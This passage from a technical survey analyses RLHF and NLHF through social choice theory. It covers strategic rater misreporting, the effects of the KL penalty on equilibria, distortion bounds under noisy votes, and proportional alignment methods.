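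Strategyproof methods avoid such lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. Suppose each rater has a different favourite worth 1 to them, all of them share a second choice worth almost 1, and everything else is worth almost nothing. Always choosing the shared second choice yields an average utility of almost 1. A dictatorship, random or not, chooses one rater's favourite and yields about 1/k. With 100 raters, that is about 1% of the best possible average, though most populations have far more in common than this one.

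Their proof is sound for methods that don't use chance, but the extension to lotteries has a gap. It assumes that every strategyproof lottery rule is a mixture of dictatorships and duples, but Gibbard's theorem also allows other unilateral rules. For example, a rule could draw a rater at random and toss a coin between their two favourites. This rule is strategyproof and would pick the shared second choice half of the time. Giving each rater many private favourites, with the shared response just below them, restores the bound for rules that use only rankings. For rules that also use the strength of preferences, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that describing all the strategyproof ones is a long-standing open problem.

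### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose an approximately strategyproof method. It fits a separate linear reward to each rater's votes, then takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

Medians discourage exaggeration. If five raters give length weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4, the median is 1 and the model writes longer answers. The rater at −1 gains nothing by claiming −100, nor does the rater at 4 by claiming 400, because the median stays at 1. Either could move it only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which would push the model in the direction they dislike.

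This works only if the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, so that only the sign of each median matters. Real features often constrain one another (a more detailed answer is usually longer), and then the proof doesn't apply. Even when it does, estimation error leaves a small incentive to lie. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the possible gain is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the possible policies.

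The paper also claims that the policy approaches the best average utility as raters and comparisons increase. This depends on a lemma that the median of many raters' weights approaches their mean, which isn't true when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters give length a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the median stays at 1 however many raters there are, but the mean is −0.6. The policy would then write long answers even though short ones would give higher average utility. One of the error terms also grows with the number of raters, k, so the number of comparisons per rater must grow faster than k², which would be very expensive with thousands of raters.

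### When pooled RLHF rewards honesty

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about standard RLHF. They also assume linear utilities, but they treat the trained model as something that answers two-way questions. Asked to choose between y and z, it picks y with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). A rater's benefit is the average, over all the questions the model will face, of

(u(y) − u(z)) · (σ(r(y) − r(z)) − ½),

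where u is the rater's own utility. The benefit is zero if the model just tosses coins.

Pooled Bradley-Terry fitting provably gives every rater exactly the benefit they would get if, for each question, someone drew a rater at random and followed that rater's vote. This result requires each question to be as common in training as it will be in use. The model's answers to particular questions may differ from those the random draw would give, but the errors cancel, as they did for each response's average win rate in the proof of the Borda result.

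Now suppose raters always vote for the response they prefer or always against it, so that they can misstate only the direction of a preference and not its intensity. A vote for your preferred answer always raises your benefit, so honesty is the best policy. If all raters also judge the questions in the same proportions, the result is equivalent to random dictatorship. (For two-way questions, random dictatorship needs only the share of raters on each side, which pooled votes provide.)

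This seems to contradict the 51/49 example, where the 51 gained by lying to BT fitting. The raters' options don't explain the difference, because those 51 also misstated only a direction, by voting for C over B. What differs is how the two analyses value the outcome. Here is how the fitted model would answer each two-way question:

| Question | Chance of the first response, honest votes | After the lie |
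|---|---|---|
| A or B | 33% | 51% |
| A or C | 69% | 51% |
| B or C | 82% | 49% |

The 51 prefer the first response in every row. The lie helps them on the first question but hurts them on the other two. If A is worth 1 to them, B ½ and C 0, and the three questions are equally common, their average benefit falls from 0.088 to 0.003. In the earlier analysis, the model gave only its top-scoring response, so the 51 could lower B's score without ever getting C.

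Which analysis fits better depends on the use. Three of the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues examine concern kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, where a system may really have to choose between two options. A chatbot can give any of a huge number of responses, and RLHF with a small τ concentrates on those with the highest scores, so for chatbots the 51/49 analysis seems closer to the truth. (A larger τ weakens the incentive to lie.)

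Even with two-way questions, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences if votes are noisy. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater who votes according to a BT model always gains by voting as if their preferences were stronger. In the earlier example, 60% of raters weakly preferred y, but it won only 35% of the vote. Those raters could raise its share to 62% by voting for y every time. It is hard to call this lying, since each of them would be voting for the answer they lean towards. The problem is small when raters are already decisive, because they have little left to exaggerate.

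Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in their four datasets because opinions weren't divided in this way. But in the data on language model responses, which cover 2,387 raters, random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest average benefit all left some people worse off than coin tosses would have.

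### How realistic are strategic raters?

A rater needs to know a lot to use these lies against BT fitting or NLHF. In the 51/49 example, the votes that matter are between B and C, so the rater doesn't see A when casting them. The rater would have to know that A is a candidate, that B is its main rival and that C is too weak to win, and have a good idea of how everyone else will vote. Paid raters who see a few randomly assigned pairs are unlikely to know any of this, and with a language model, the candidates may not exist yet when the raters vote.

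The groups would also have to be large. In a pool of 10,000 raters with the same preferences as in the examples, more than 4,700 would have to lie in the 51/49 case. In the 45/30/25 case, just over 1,000 would have to lie to manipulate BT fitting, and more than 2,500 to manipulate NLHF. One rater in such a pool could change the winner only if the result were almost tied. But the relevant pool may be much smaller than the total number of raters, because few raters judge any particular kind of prompt. A handful of people who cover most of the prompts on a specialised topic could have substantial influence.

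Exaggeration needs much less planning. A rater who wants shorter answers can always vote for the shorter one, even when the longer one is more accurate and they prefer it. They don't need to know anything about the other candidates or raters, and the reward model may carry the effect over to prompts they never saw. Exaggeration seems a more likely problem than burying, and it would be hard to detect because the votes look like those of a rater who cares a great deal about length.

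Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport to amplify biases and reinforce narratives they favour, but don't document a case. They also distinguish strategic raters from attackers who corrupt part of the data to damage the model, a problem other researchers have studied separately. Other researchers propose paying raters in ways that reward honest answers, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

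The risk of manipulation probably depends most on where the votes come from. A developer that hires raters can assign pairs at random, hide the other candidates and compare each rater's votes with the others'. It has much less control over feedback from the public, who can choose what to vote on, vote many times and organise openly. For public votes, it would be unwise to rely on manipulation being hard to coordinate.

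## What the penalty for leaving the reference policy changes

The guarantees for NLHF so far mostly assume training without a KL penalty, but developers using either method penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that without this penalty a model can learn too much from one reward and do worse on inputs unlike its training data, a problem known as over-optimisation. Munos and colleagues add another reason for the penalty: a preference model may be more accurate for responses like those the reference policy produces, especially if that policy generated the data used to train the preference model.

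The penalty makes the NLHF policy steadier, but the policy is then no longer a maximal lottery.

### The two regularised policies

Take a single prompt and suppose the policy can give each response any probability. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives the formula behind DPO:

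π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z.

In NLHF, both players pay a penalty. The first player's payoff becomes

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

If the opponent's policy π′ is fixed, its penalty is a constant. The first player then faces the same problem as in RLHF, with the win rate P(y ≻ π′) in place of the reward. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

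π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

The policy appears on both sides of the equation because each response's probability depends on how often that response beats the policy's output. With three or more responses, one generally has to solve the equation numerically.

With the penalty, the game has only one solution. By symmetry, the best payoff either player can guarantee is ½. If π and π′ both guarantee ½, no policy can get more than ½ against π, so both are best replies to it. The formula gives exactly one best reply to each opponent, so π and π′ must be the same policy. Without the penalty this argument fails, because several responses can tie as best replies.

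Both formulas multiply the reference probability, so a response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes this kind of training as reweighting responses the base model already supports. Neither method can produce a Condorcet winner that the reference policy never gives, however large the majorities that prefer it to each alternative.

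### The 51/49 example with a penalty

In the 51/49 example, A is the Condorcet winner and B has the highest Borda score. With a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, the trained policies are:

| τ | RLHF: A, B, C | NLHF: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29%, 58%, 13% | 34%, 38%, 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.1%, 99.9%, 0% | 46.5%, 50.0%, 3.5% |
| 0.01 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 73%, 27%, 0% |
| 0.001 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

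At τ = 0.1, NLHF gives B slightly more often than A, even though A is the Condorcet winner. Always giving A would incur a penalty of 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11, while A's win rate is never more than 0.01 above one half. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium by the largest lead an opponent can gain after both penalties. For a policy that always gives A, that lead is about 0.10.

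B comes out ahead of A because the policy still gives C some of the time. The difference between their win rates is

P(A ≻ π) − P(B ≻ π) = 0.01 − 0.5 · π(C),

so A is likelier than B only if the policy gives C less than 2% of the time, which requires τ to be below about 0.08. The same 2% threshold appeared in BT fitting, where it applied to C's share of the sampled responses. This is no coincidence. As in self-play, win rates against the policy are Borda scores with the policy's own responses as opponents, and regularised NLHF raises responses in the order of those scores. A large τ keeps the policy close to the reference, and NLHF then ranks responses much as a Borda count against the reference policy's output would. As τ shrinks, the policy stops producing weak responses such as C, and beating them no longer helps B.

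RLHF never makes this correction, because its scores are fixed before the penalty applies. Reducing τ only makes B more dominant.

### How small τ has to be

With two responses, the NLHF equation has an exact solution. If y beats z by a margin of m, then

π(y)/π(z) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(z) · e^(m/(2τ)).

RLHF replaces m/2 with the BT score gap, log(P(y ≻ z)/P(z ≻ y)). With equal reference probabilities, the chance that each policy gives y is:

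| Votes for y | RLHF, τ = 1 | RLHF, τ = 0.1 | NLHF, τ = 1 | NLHF, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 52.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 60% | 98% |

The same τ therefore has a different effect in the two methods. For close votes the BT score gap is about four times m/2, so NLHF needs a τ about a quarter as large to move the policy equally far from the reference. No fixed conversion works for all votes, because the score gap grows without limit as a vote approaches unanimity, while m/2 never exceeds one half. A developer who switches from RLHF to NLHF and keeps the old τ will get a policy much closer to the reference.

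With more responses, a bound shows when a Condorcet winner w takes over. Suppose w beats every other response by a margin of at least m. Against the equilibrium policy π, always giving w wins at least ½ + (m/2)(1 − π(w)) of the votes and incurs a penalty of τ log(1/π_ref(w)). No policy can come out ahead of the equilibrium, so

1 − π(w) ≤ (2τ/m) · log(1/π_ref(w)).

NLHF thus recovers Condorcet consistency when τ is small compared with the margins, and τ must be smaller still if the reference policy rarely produces w. In the 51/49 example, the bound guarantees A at least 90% probability once τ is below 0.0009, though by exact calculation τ only needs to be below about 0.0045.

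A reference policy that gives one response a very high probability can outweigh a clear majority of raters. If it gives z 99% of the time and y 1%, and raters prefer y by 60 to 40, NLHF makes y the more likely response only if τ is below 0.022. For a 51–49 majority, τ must be below 0.0022. Developers normally use one τ for all prompts, so the same model may follow the majority where it is large and stay close to the reference policy where raters are almost evenly split.

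An experiment with a different penalty also suggests that a small enough penalty does little harm. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) use a regularised version of the margin game to choose the best AI agent for each prompt. They penalised the sum of squared probabilities and tested the result on simulated votes from three voters. Penalty weights up to 0.01 did not significantly change how much an opponent could beat the solution by in the unpenalised game, and larger weights increased this amount slightly.

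### The conditions that survive

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proves that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of maximal lotteries and that Borda's rule still fails key axioms when regularised. It concludes that these results favour training methods like NLHF over standard RLHF.

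Ma and colleagues credit Ezgi Korkmaz with four results for the KL-regularised equilibrium: independence of irrelevant alternatives, population-consistency, a regularised form of Pareto efficiency, and approximate strategyproofness. They cite a 2026 ICML paper called *The axiomatic value of regularization in AI alignment from human preferences*. The titles differ, but the conference, year and subject match, so it is very probably the same work. Ma and colleagues don't define the regularised conditions, so the versions below follow from the equilibrium equation and may differ from Korkmaz's.

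**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** holds for comparisons between whole policies. Whether π beats π′ after both penalties depends only on votes between responses that the two policies can give. If the developer removes other responses and scales up the remaining reference probabilities so that they sum to 1, both KL terms change by the same constant, which cancels. A penalty on squared distance from the reference wouldn't generally have this property.

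The condition doesn't hold for individual responses. In the 51/49 example with τ = 0.1, removing C raises A's probability from 46.5% to 52.5% and lowers B's from 50.0% to 47.5%, so A becomes more likely than B.

**Population-consistency** holds if both groups of raters have the same reference policy and τ. The averaging argument for maximal lotteries still applies, so an equilibrium that both groups share is also the unique solution to the equation for the combined population.

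The penalty can make the solution unique when there are ties. Suppose three raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, and three others hold the reverse rankings. Each group's only maximal lottery is an equal mixture. In the combined population every pair is tied, so every lottery is maximal, including one that always gives A. This violates the condition that Brandl and colleagues call strong population-consistency. With a KL penalty and equal reference probabilities, the equal mixture is the only solution for the combined population too.

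With the penalty, **Pareto efficiency** applies only to how probabilities change from the reference policy. If every rater prefers y to z and votes by a consistent ranking, y has a higher win rate than z against any policy that sometimes gives y or z, so π(y)/π_ref(y) is larger than π(z)/π_ref(z). This is much weaker than the original guarantee that z gets zero probability. If the reference policy gives z 99% of the time and y 1%, and every rater prefers y, NLHF with τ = 0.2 still gives z 89% of the time. RLHF with free scores would always give y in this case, because a unanimous vote pushes the score gap up without limit.

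**Approximate strategyproofness** follows from the way the penalty limits sudden changes. Ma and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, a small change in the margins can move the equilibrium only a small distance. Their proof assumes a penalty whose slope stays finite as a probability approaches zero. KL doesn't meet that condition, but the argument still works because the KL equilibrium never removes a response that the reference policy gives. One rater among n can change any preference probability by at most 1/n, and the bound then becomes

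largest possible gain from a lie ≤ 1/(2nτ),

for a rater whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. With 10,000 raters and τ = 0.01, the limit is 0.005. With 100 raters and the same τ it is 0.5, which offers almost no protection.

The penalty also changes which lies benefit a rater. Without it, a rater in the first section's group of 23 who held B ≻ C ≻ A could raise B's probability from 64% to 78% by reporting C ≻ B ≻ A. With τ = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the same lie lowers B's probability from 42% to 37% and raises C's from 37% to 44%. If A is worth nothing to the rater, the lie still helps when C is worth more than about 70% as much as B, but the gain is at most about 0.02 times B's value.

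The penalty also reduces the effect of honest changes of mind. If two of A's supporters in the 51/49 example adopted the other group's ranking, A's probability would fall from 46.5% to 42% with τ = 0.1. Without a penalty, it would fall from 100% to zero.

Ma and colleagues warn that Korkmaz's guarantees don't hold in general for penalties other than KL. But the argument for population-consistency works for any penalty that leaves a single equilibrium, and the bound on sudden changes holds, with different constants, for a broad class of strongly convex penalties. The exponential formula and the Pareto guarantee for ratios depend on KL. With a squared-distance penalty, the comparison would be between the differences π(y) − π_ref(y) instead of ratios, and a response's probability could fall to zero.

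### What the penalty gives up

Brandl and colleagues note that only maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency, cloning-consistency and Condorcet-consistency together, so a regularised rule, which returns something else, must violate at least one of them. Regularised NLHF satisfies population-consistency but not Condorcet-consistency. Brandl and Brandt's 2026 version of the result uses a weaker condition, which requires that if a response loses no pairwise vote, the policy that always gives it is among the rule's allowed outputs. Regularised NLHF fails this condition too, because with a KL penalty the policy never gives one response every time unless the reference policy already does.

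With the penalty, cloning-consistency depends on the reference policy. If several wordings of an answer are exact clones that raters can't tell apart, they have equal win rates, so the group behaves like one response with their combined reference probability. Splitting an answer's reference probability among new wordings therefore doesn't change the answer's total probability. But if each new wording adds reference probability of its own, that total rises even though the votes are the same.

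Inferior clones have a further effect. In the earlier paraphrase example, 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and everyone finds B′ slightly worse than B. Let the reference policy give A one half and B the other half, then split B's half equally with B′. With τ = 0.1, A's probability changes as follows:

| Method | Before adding B′ | After adding B′ |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 98% | 9% |
| NLHF | 73% | 76% |

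NLHF is no longer exactly cloning-consistent, but the change is small. RLHF reverses its choice because B′ changes the BT scores before the penalty applies. (If the reference policy instead gave all three responses equal probability, A's probability under NLHF would fall to 64%.)

This example supports the ICML paper's preference for NLHF better than population-consistency or the weaker form of Pareto efficiency, because regularised RLHF also meets those two conditions when scores are free and pairs are sampled evenly. The case for NLHF also depends on τ, since a strong penalty moves NLHF towards Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues report that NLHF's bound on lost average utility holds for any τ, but only in comparison with policies that stay equally close to the reference.

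## How the average rater and the outvoted minority fare

A vote shows which response a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the college-admissions chatbot mentioned in the section on BT fitting. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. That helps the majority slightly and badly hurts low-income students, who rely on the chatbot to learn how they could afford college.

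Some made-up utilities show how this happens:

| | Share of raters | Answer mentions the grant | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| High income | 80% | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.46 |

If each rater votes for the answer they prefer, leaving the grant out wins 80 to 20. RLHF with a small τ and NLHF would then both leave it out every time, although mentioning it gives higher average utility.

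### When votes track average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which BT fitting ranks responses by average utility. Each rater's deviation from a response's average utility must be independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response. (Small differences in average utility must also be able to change some votes.) A random rater is then equally likely to prefer either of two responses with the same average, so the vote splits evenly. Raising one response's average tips the vote towards it. The response with the highest average utility therefore beats all the others, and NLHF picks it too.

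The grant example breaks the condition because income affects the two utilities in opposite directions, so the students who gain most from one answer lose most from the other.

One might hope that BT fitting goes wrong only when the majority does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it can also go wrong when every pairwise majority favours the response with the higher average utility. The 51/49 example shows how, given suitable utilities:

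| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: 51 raters | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| First population: 49 raters | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| First population: average | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Second population: 51 raters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second population: 49 raters | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Second population: average | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the first population, the majority votes and average utilities both give the order A, B, C, but BT fitting puts B first. In the second, B has the highest average utility, and A, which NLHF chooses, provides little more than half as much. If raters vote without error, the two populations cast identical votes, so no method that uses only those votes can get both right, however many it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every method of learning from such comparisons.

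They also show that BT fitting measures a response's Borda score instead of its utility. The Borda score is the response's average percentile across raters, where its percentile for each rater is the share of responses that the rater likes less, counting ties as half. Percentiles compress extreme opinions. If a rater's utilities follow a normal distribution, a response one standard deviation above that rater's mean is at the 84th percentile, and one three standard deviations above is at the 99.9th. The first standard deviation therefore adds 34 points, while the next two together add only 16.

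Suppose a change to a middling answer raises its utility by three standard deviations for 20% of raters and lowers it by half a standard deviation for the other 80%. Average utility rises by 0.2 standard deviations, but the average percentile falls by about five points. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this compression is always bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

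### Measuring the loss

Noisy votes carry some information about how much people care. Suppose each rater votes according to a BT model with their own utilities, choosing y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where the choice sharpness β sets how strongly a utility difference determines the vote. With β = 5, the high-income students in the table would vote to leave out the grant only 56% of the time, because they hardly care, while the low-income students would vote to mention it 98% of the time. Mentioning the grant would win 55% of the pooled vote, and both methods would choose it. With β = 50, the high-income students would vote much more consistently, and mentioning the grant would win only 26%.

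Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a method can lose when raters vote this way and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, a population gets half the average utility it could have had. If votes contain no noise, neither Borda nor any Condorcet-consistent rule has finite distortion.

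With noise, and without a KL limit, the exact worst case for NLHF is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is (½ + o(1))β, where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as β grows. When each rater casts one vote, no method can guarantee a better ratio for a large number of responses. For Borda, and so for RLHF as τ approaches zero, Gölz and colleagues prove only a range, from (1 − o(1))β up to the square of the NLHF figure, which is of order β². Their formulas give:

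| β | NLHF | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

Which row is realistic depends on how reliably people vote. Gölz and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that a rater might choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time. That rate implies a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for NLHF, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case.

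### Bounding the curve with straight lines

If the chance of winning a vote rose linearly with the utility difference, the pooled vote would show which of two responses had the higher average utility. But the chance follows a logistic curve, which flattens as the difference grows, so strong preferences count for less than they should. The proof measures how far the curve departs from a straight line.

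Consider how far a rater's chance of choosing y lies above one half. When the rater prefers y, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4. When the rater prefers z, the curve lies below the straight line that joins its values at differences of −1 and 0. That line has the smaller slope σ(β) − ½. Because utilities are never negative, one bound covers both cases, and averaging it over raters gives

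P(y ≻ z) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · U(y) − (σ(β) − ½) · U(z),

where U is average utility. With β = 5, the two coefficients are 1.25 and 0.493.

Now let y come from the NLHF policy π and z from the policy π* with the highest average utility. No policy beats π on average, so π wins at least half of the votes against π*, and the right side can't be negative. Therefore

U(π*) / U(π) ≤ (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½),

which is another way of writing the formula above. With β = 5, it is 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53.

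The argument for Borda uses the lines twice, because the Borda winner does well against the average sampled response but not necessarily against the best one. One use compares the winner with that average and the other brings in the best response, so the factor of 2.53 is squared, giving 6.42.

With a KL limit, the NLHF proof barely changes. Both players must stay within the limit, so the best permitted policy is a possible opponent, and π doesn't lose to it.

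### How RLHF can fail under a KL limit

Borda's upper bound no longer protects RLHF once a KL limit applies. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which the loss grows exponentially with β. With β = 10, a version with three responses looks like this:

| Response | Utility to 1 rater in 2,200 | Utility to everyone else | Average utility | Votes won against G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.035% |
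| F | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.050% |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 | – |

G is by far the best response, and the pipeline draws it about 22,000 times as often as either E or F. Almost every comparison involving E or F is therefore against G. Both lose nearly all of these votes, but F loses slightly fewer because its few supporters are consistent. BT fitting therefore scores F above E, although E would win 73% of votes against F.

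The mistake does harm only when the policy can't give G. Suppose the reference policy gives E and F about half the time each, and G so rarely that no policy within the KL limit can give it noticeably often. If the limit still lets the policy give E or F nearly every time, RLHF chooses F, even though E's average utility is about 220 times F's. NLHF uses the direct vote between E and F, and the corresponding ratio for NLHF can't exceed 5.

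With β = 5, the proportions in the published proof give a ratio of only 3, but the ratio is about 8.5 if F's supporters make up 2.3% of raters and G is common enough in the comparisons.

The failure depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses the policy can give. A developer could create this mismatch by reusing votes on another model's answers. Many developers instead collect votes on answers from the model they are about to train. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do as badly when the comparisons come from that model, the reference policy. The only lower bound they know for that case is Borda's.

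NLHF also keeps its guarantee when the pipeline doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently, whereas RLHF's distortion can be unbounded in that case. Gölz and colleagues find this concerning for Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Worst cases and second votes

The populations that produce these worst cases are unusual. In the one behind the 2.53 limit, with β = 5, about 2.5% of raters value one response, S, at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 97.5% value S at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every pairwise vote then splits exactly in half. S has an average utility of 0.025, compared with 0.010 for any other response, but S can't be identified from the votes. A method can only guess, and with many responses to choose from, it will probably miss S.

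The ratio of 2.53 corresponds to a loss of only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Halving all the utilities, adding ½ to each and doubling β would leave every vote unchanged but reduce the ratio to 1.01. Since NLHF wins at least half of the votes against the best policy, its loss relative to that policy can't exceed about 0.21 when β = 5. The loss comes close to that limit when 42% of raters lose a full point of utility and the other 58% gain 0.36.

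If a developer could ask the same rater about the same pairs many times, the votes would reveal that rater's utilities up to a constant, and the loss would disappear. Even a second vote can help. Suppose each rater compares S with two other responses, and the two votes are independent given the rater's utilities. A rater would pick S both times in 25.6% of cases, compared with 25% for any other response. Detecting that difference would take roughly 20,000 raters.

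Two votes from each rater still wouldn't be enough to tell whether the minority loves S or hates it. If 2.5% of raters valued S at 0 and everything else at 1, and the rest valued S at 0.01 and everything else at 0, the pattern of votes would be the same. Tossing a coin to choose between S and another response would keep the ratio down to 1.43 in both populations. A third vote from each rater would distinguish the two populations.

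BT fitting and NLHF gain nothing from these extra votes because they ignore which votes came from the same person, so the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues still applies to both. Halpern and colleagues report more positive results for methods that use this information. If utilities are linear in known features and some further conditions hold, two comparisons per rater identify the whole mix of rater types. In another model, asking raters to pick the best of three responses can achieve something similar. The time a rater takes to answer may also show how much they care.

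### When one response takes everything

High average utility can hide large differences between people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities, is higher for the first. With one comparison per rater, we can't tell which response is which, because each wins half of the votes either way.

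Both methods can also concentrate on a single response. In the 51/49 example, RLHF with a small τ always gives B and NLHF always gives A, so about half of the raters never get their first choice under either method. Halpern and colleagues use "preference collapse" to mean that training narrows a model's behaviour and amplifies majority views, even when the reward supports a wider range of responses.

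*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes two conditions to prevent this. Population-proportional alignment requires each response's probability to be at least α times the share of raters who rank it first. α may vary with the population but must always be positive, and α = 1 means exact proportionality. Population-bounded manipulability requires that, when a group making up a share w of raters has the same favourite, the probability of that favourite never exceeds γw + (1 − γ), whatever the group reports, for some fixed γ above zero. A group could then make its favourite certain only if it included every rater.

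RLHF and NLHF violate both conditions. In the 51/49 example, each gives zero probability to a response that about half of the raters rank first, so no positive α works. To show that RLHF can be manipulated, the paper uses the 45/30/25 population from the section on misreporting, where 45% of raters can get their favourite every time by falsely ranking A lower.

Its example for NLHF has three groups of almost equal size, each with a different favourite and no preference between the other two responses. If the groups have 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of the raters, NLHF always gives the first group's favourite. But if the third group claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first group's, the preferences form a cycle, and NLHF's lottery gives the third group's favourite 94% of the time. That figure approaches 100% as the group sizes approach equality.

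Random dictatorship would satisfy both conditions perfectly, but pooled pairwise votes don't reveal how many raters rank each response first. They do give an upper limit. Raters who rank y first choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed y's lowest win rate against any other response. Call this lowest win rate m(y). The proposed method sets

π(y) = m(y) / Σ_z m(z).

In the 51/49 example, the lowest win rates are 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and zero for C, so the policy gives A 51% of the time and B 49%, exactly in proportion to their support. In the 45/30/25 example, the lowest win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.25 for C, so the policy gives A 44% of the time, B 36% and C 20%. A is the first choice of 30% of raters, B of 45% and C of 25%. A gets more than its share because many raters put it second. If B's supporters bury A as before, B rises only to 45%, their true share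 of the population.

The method always satisfies α ≥ 1/Σ m(z). A developer can calculate this lower bound from the votes, and it is 0.8 in the second example. But no method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. For 1,000 responses, that limit is 0.002. If all pairs tie, the votes may come from a population in which half of the raters rank one response first and the other half rank it last, and the votes don't identify that response.

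Duplicates are a more practical problem. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, so the method gives A 60% and B 40%. If there is also an exact copy of B, each version of B still has a lowest win rate of 0.4, so together they get 0.8/1.4, or 57%. Ten versions would get 87%. A developer would have to group answers by the view they express before applying the method, and would again face the difficult question of when two answers count as the same.

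### Proportionality against majority rule

No method can satisfy both population-proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency. With two responses and a 60–40 vote, Condorcet consistency requires always choosing the majority's response, so the response the other 40% prefer is never chosen.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore adds a setting, written here as s, that moves between the two by making π(y) proportional to m(y) · e^(s·m(y)). Setting s = 0 gives the original method. As s grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest m(y). If there is a Condorcet winner, it is that response, because every other response loses to it and so has a lowest win rate below one half. In the 51/49 example, A gets 51% at s = 0, 56% at s = 10 and 88% at s = 100.

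The researchers tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against a film drawn at random, RLHF's choice won 78% of votes and NLHF's won 77%, but both had an α of zero. The proportional method won only 60%, but its α was 0.49, so even the worst-served group's favourite appeared about half as often as its support warranted. Raising s increased the win rate to 78% and reduced α to zero. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 0.061 under RLHF and 0.012 under NLHF, but by less than 0.001 under the proportional method at s = 1.

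The results for language models are weaker. The researchers trained a model with three billion parameters to name a favourite colour, using 1,000 simulated raters and ten colours. At s = 0, α was only 0.09 and the win rate against the untrained model was 62%. With DPO, α was zero and the win rate was 86%. They also simulated two groups split 80–20 on 52,000 ordinary prompts. When the groups differed over whether answers should be friendly, α was 0.50 for the proportional method and 0.38 for DPO, with win rates of 84% and 85%. When they differed over how expert the answers should be, α was 0.14 and 0.13. Another language model judged which group each answer suited, which the researchers say added noise. The method clearly works when a developer can list the options, as with the films, but its benefit for open-ended answers is still uncertain.

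### Can a Nash game match preferences?

Shi and colleagues study a related goal called preference matching, which requires the policy to equal a target that fully reflects the diversity of preferences. They consider replacing P(y ≻ z) in the NLHF game with another payoff, Ψ(P(y ≻ z)). They conclude that no smooth, learnable Ψ can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even when the votes follow a BT model. They call this a fundamental limitation of game-theoretic alignment.

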